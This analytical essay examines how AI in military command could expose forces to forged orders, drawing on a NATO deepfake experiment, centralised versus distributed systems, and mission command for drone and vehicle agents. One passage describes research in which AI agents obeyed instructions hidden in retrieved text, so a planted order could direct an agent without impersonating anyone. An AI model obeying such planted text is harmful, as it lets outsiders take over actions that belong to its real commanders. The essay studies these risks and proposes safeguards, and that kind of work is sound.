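If Matei and Reed are right, the captain will have more freedom but fewer facts to test an order against. If one of the 40 bridge reports said that the bridge was standing, the summary would probably leave it out. Their article opens with a fictional Ukrainian officer who requests a strike on a halted column after AI suggests that the column may mark an artillery position. He sees only the alert that concerns him, so if somebody has tampered with it, he has little other information to judge by.

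Distilling reports into short messages would do less harm if each message included its source. A captain who reads "Tanks at the ford, from one drone image at 0540" knows what to check and how much to rely on it. AI could also send every lieutenant the current purposes of the battalion and brigade, which commanders often leave out of their intent statements and which tend to get lost in hurried retelling. Knowing these purposes helps subordinates notice false orders, but they become more dependent on the program if it passes on only conclusions.

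If AI instead strengthens central control, a commander could see within minutes that a forged order had sent a company to the wrong place. But a deceiver inside the system could falsify the display he relies on. His companies would also get used to frequent, unexplained corrections, like the German pilots who obeyed the voices from Kingsdown.

The Defence Horizon Journal article predicts that small units will have their own AI, which will use their own sensors and not depend on headquarters. A company with such a system could check a report of tanks even if the deceiver controlled everything at battalion. But the article also warns that junior leaders under time pressure will tend to follow AI recommendations without scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. A deceiver might then find the company's system easier to fool than its captain.

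### Officers who acted on a deepfake

An experiment in late 2025 tested something close to the first step of a tainted order. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that her company supported NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency in a study of how AI-made content influences military decisions. Reality Defender sells software that detects deepfakes, which are fabricated videos, images or voices.

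According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, Reality Defender gave experienced war planners a realistic scenario that mixed trustworthy AI analysis and data with hostile AI analytic tools and deepfakes. The planners also had detailed and accurate situation reports, but they repeatedly ignored these in favour of a single fabricated news video, and ordered military action in the fictional region of Valkenvania because of it.

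The experiment tested false information, not false orders. Nobody impersonated a superior, and the planners chose the action themselves. But in a real headquarters the result would have been an order based on false information, which a captain could have exposed only through what they saw on the ground or through someone who had read the accurate reports.

The result deserves caution because Biometric Update relies on the company's account, and the company profits if armies fear deepfakes. The report does not give the number of planners or mention a comparison group that saw the same scenario without the video. The company concludes that the planners' training was not at fault, but the experiment could not show that without including planners with different training. Planners in an exercise may also act on a dramatic event because they assume the organisers want them to. The experiment shows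 at most that accurate information does not protect officers who prefer a vivid falsehood. It does not show how often this happens, and it did not compare mission command with detailed command.

### Are centralised forces easier to deceive?

Askew and Salinas claim in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the centralised forces of Russia and China are more exposed if someone deceives their AI. To see when this would be true, suppose an army has ten brigades and a deceiver has a 20% chance of fooling any one AI system.

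| | One central system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of brigades fooled | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one brigade is fooled | 20% | 89% |
| Chance that all ten are fooled | 20% | About 1 in 10 million |

Centralisation does not change the average, but it makes both complete success and complete failure much more likely. Askew and Salinas are right about a deceiver who needs the whole army to move the wrong way. A deceiver who needs only one brigade to leave a gap, or one company to close a bridge, would do better against the army with ten systems. The table does not account for the possibility that undeceived brigades might warn the deceived one.

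The comparison also assumes that the ten systems are independent. If every brigade in a Western army runs the same model on data from the same satellites, the left-hand column applies to that army too, whatever its doctrine. Richard and colleagues make the related point that the behaviour of a group of AI agents with a shared memory can shift all at once.

The claim is plausible for Russia and less certain for China, and neither case includes a real deception of a central AI. The Defence Horizon Journal article describes Russian command as rigid and centralised, and cites observers who credited Ukraine's early successes to mission command. It also notes that some Chinese military thinkers now advocate more local initiative. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese forces train to mislead an enemy's AI with altered vehicles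 and poisoned data, and that leaders also drill their teams to spot when their own machines are wrong. These drills address the weakness that Askew and Salinas describe but may not remove it, because a soldier who spots an error still has to persuade a superior who may trust the machine more than the soldier.

### When the subordinate is a machine

A commander may soon give orders to AI agents as well as receive advice from them. Jensen and Kwon suggest that a soldier could state his intent to a swarm of drones if he and the algorithm shared enough reference points. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of mission command for machines and examines six of its common principles, drawing on an earlier assessment of how far each suits a machine. According to that assessment, acceptance of risk suits a machine, mutual trust does not, and shared understanding,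 commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative are suitable only in some circumstances.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and the commander tells an unmanned vehicle to take him to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks to be notified if a route change would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle gives a back-brief and leaves. Later, a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander later learns of this and approves.

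For a casualty and a fallen tree, this is good disciplined initiative. But in a force worried about false orders, the design has the same weakness as command by negation, because a deceiver who jams the radio frees the vehicle from its limits. If a forger had given the vehicle its purpose, it would pursue that purpose with more freedom the longer it was out of contact. A rule that allows detours during a radio failure but forbids anything irreversible would keep most of the benefit.

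Mission command protects a force against false orders partly because a human subordinate knows things that his headquarters did not tell him. A vehicle with only a map and a camera has little such knowledge. An AI agent that searches for its own information could do better, and might connect a roadblock at Marl with a vote in parliament sooner than the captain would. But searching also exposes the agent to false orders. Richard and colleagues describe research in which AI agents treated instructions hidden in retrieved text as commands. A human would throw away a leaflet telling him to close the bridge, but an agent might close it. A deceiver could then issue a false order without impersonating a commander, by putting it somewhere the agent will look.

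Detailed command avoids part of this problem. Freestone points out that a programming language gives each symbol one meaning regardless of context, while ordinary speech depends on what speaker and listener already share. Armies reduce the ambiguity with fixed formats, standard vocabulary and readback, but cannot remove it. A false story about saboteurs will not make a machine act if it accepts only exact, authenticated commands. But the machine will execute commands from anyone who has the right codes, without the reluctance that made some district commanders wait for news on 20 July 1944.

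Engineers can combine the two approaches. The methods that Richard and colleagues review include programs that check each action against fixed rules just before an agent carries it out, and block the action if it breaks one. The vehicle could then choose its own route but would need codes from both battalion and brigade before it blocked a public road. The check works even when the forger has completely fooled the agent. An insider who can edit the rules can defeat the check, so the people who write the orders should not also maintain the rules.

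Using machines also removes people who could refuse an order even without detecting that it was false. In a 2024 thesis that the U.S. Army summarises, Dash Dalrymple warns that delegating decisions to AI may remove human subordinates who can refuse an unethical order. The conscripts in Algeria in 1961 each decided for themselves whether to obey. Designers could program machines to refuse certain orders, but one software change could remove that safeguard from every machine in the army.

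A commander also cannot count on one AI agent to object when another goes wrong. Agents inherit the limitations of the model they run on, so if every agent in a force runs on the same model, a false order that fools one may well fool the others. Richard and colleagues point out that not even the developers can interpret a model's internal mechanisms. Developers have to judge the model by its behaviour in tests, so some failures may appear only after an army has fielded it. Richard and colleagues cite failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026 as a sign that such testing is still unreliable.

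A commander watching AI agents may not be able to tell why one has changed its behavior, just as a colonel who finds a captain out of place may not know the reason. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system changes its priorities either because it has new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the two look the same from outside. The commander can ask the agent for its reason, as the colonel can ask the captain, but the studies of AI judges show how easily a persuasive written reason can mislead whoever relies on it.

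Machine subordinates do have one advantage for research, in that a laboratory could give the same false order to a thousand copies of one AI agent. It could tell half of them the purpose and the rest only the task, then count how many queried the order, carried it out or went beyond it. Richard and colleagues' warnings apply here too. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, and an agent that keeps a memory changes with use, so the results might not hold for one that had spent a month in a working headquarters.
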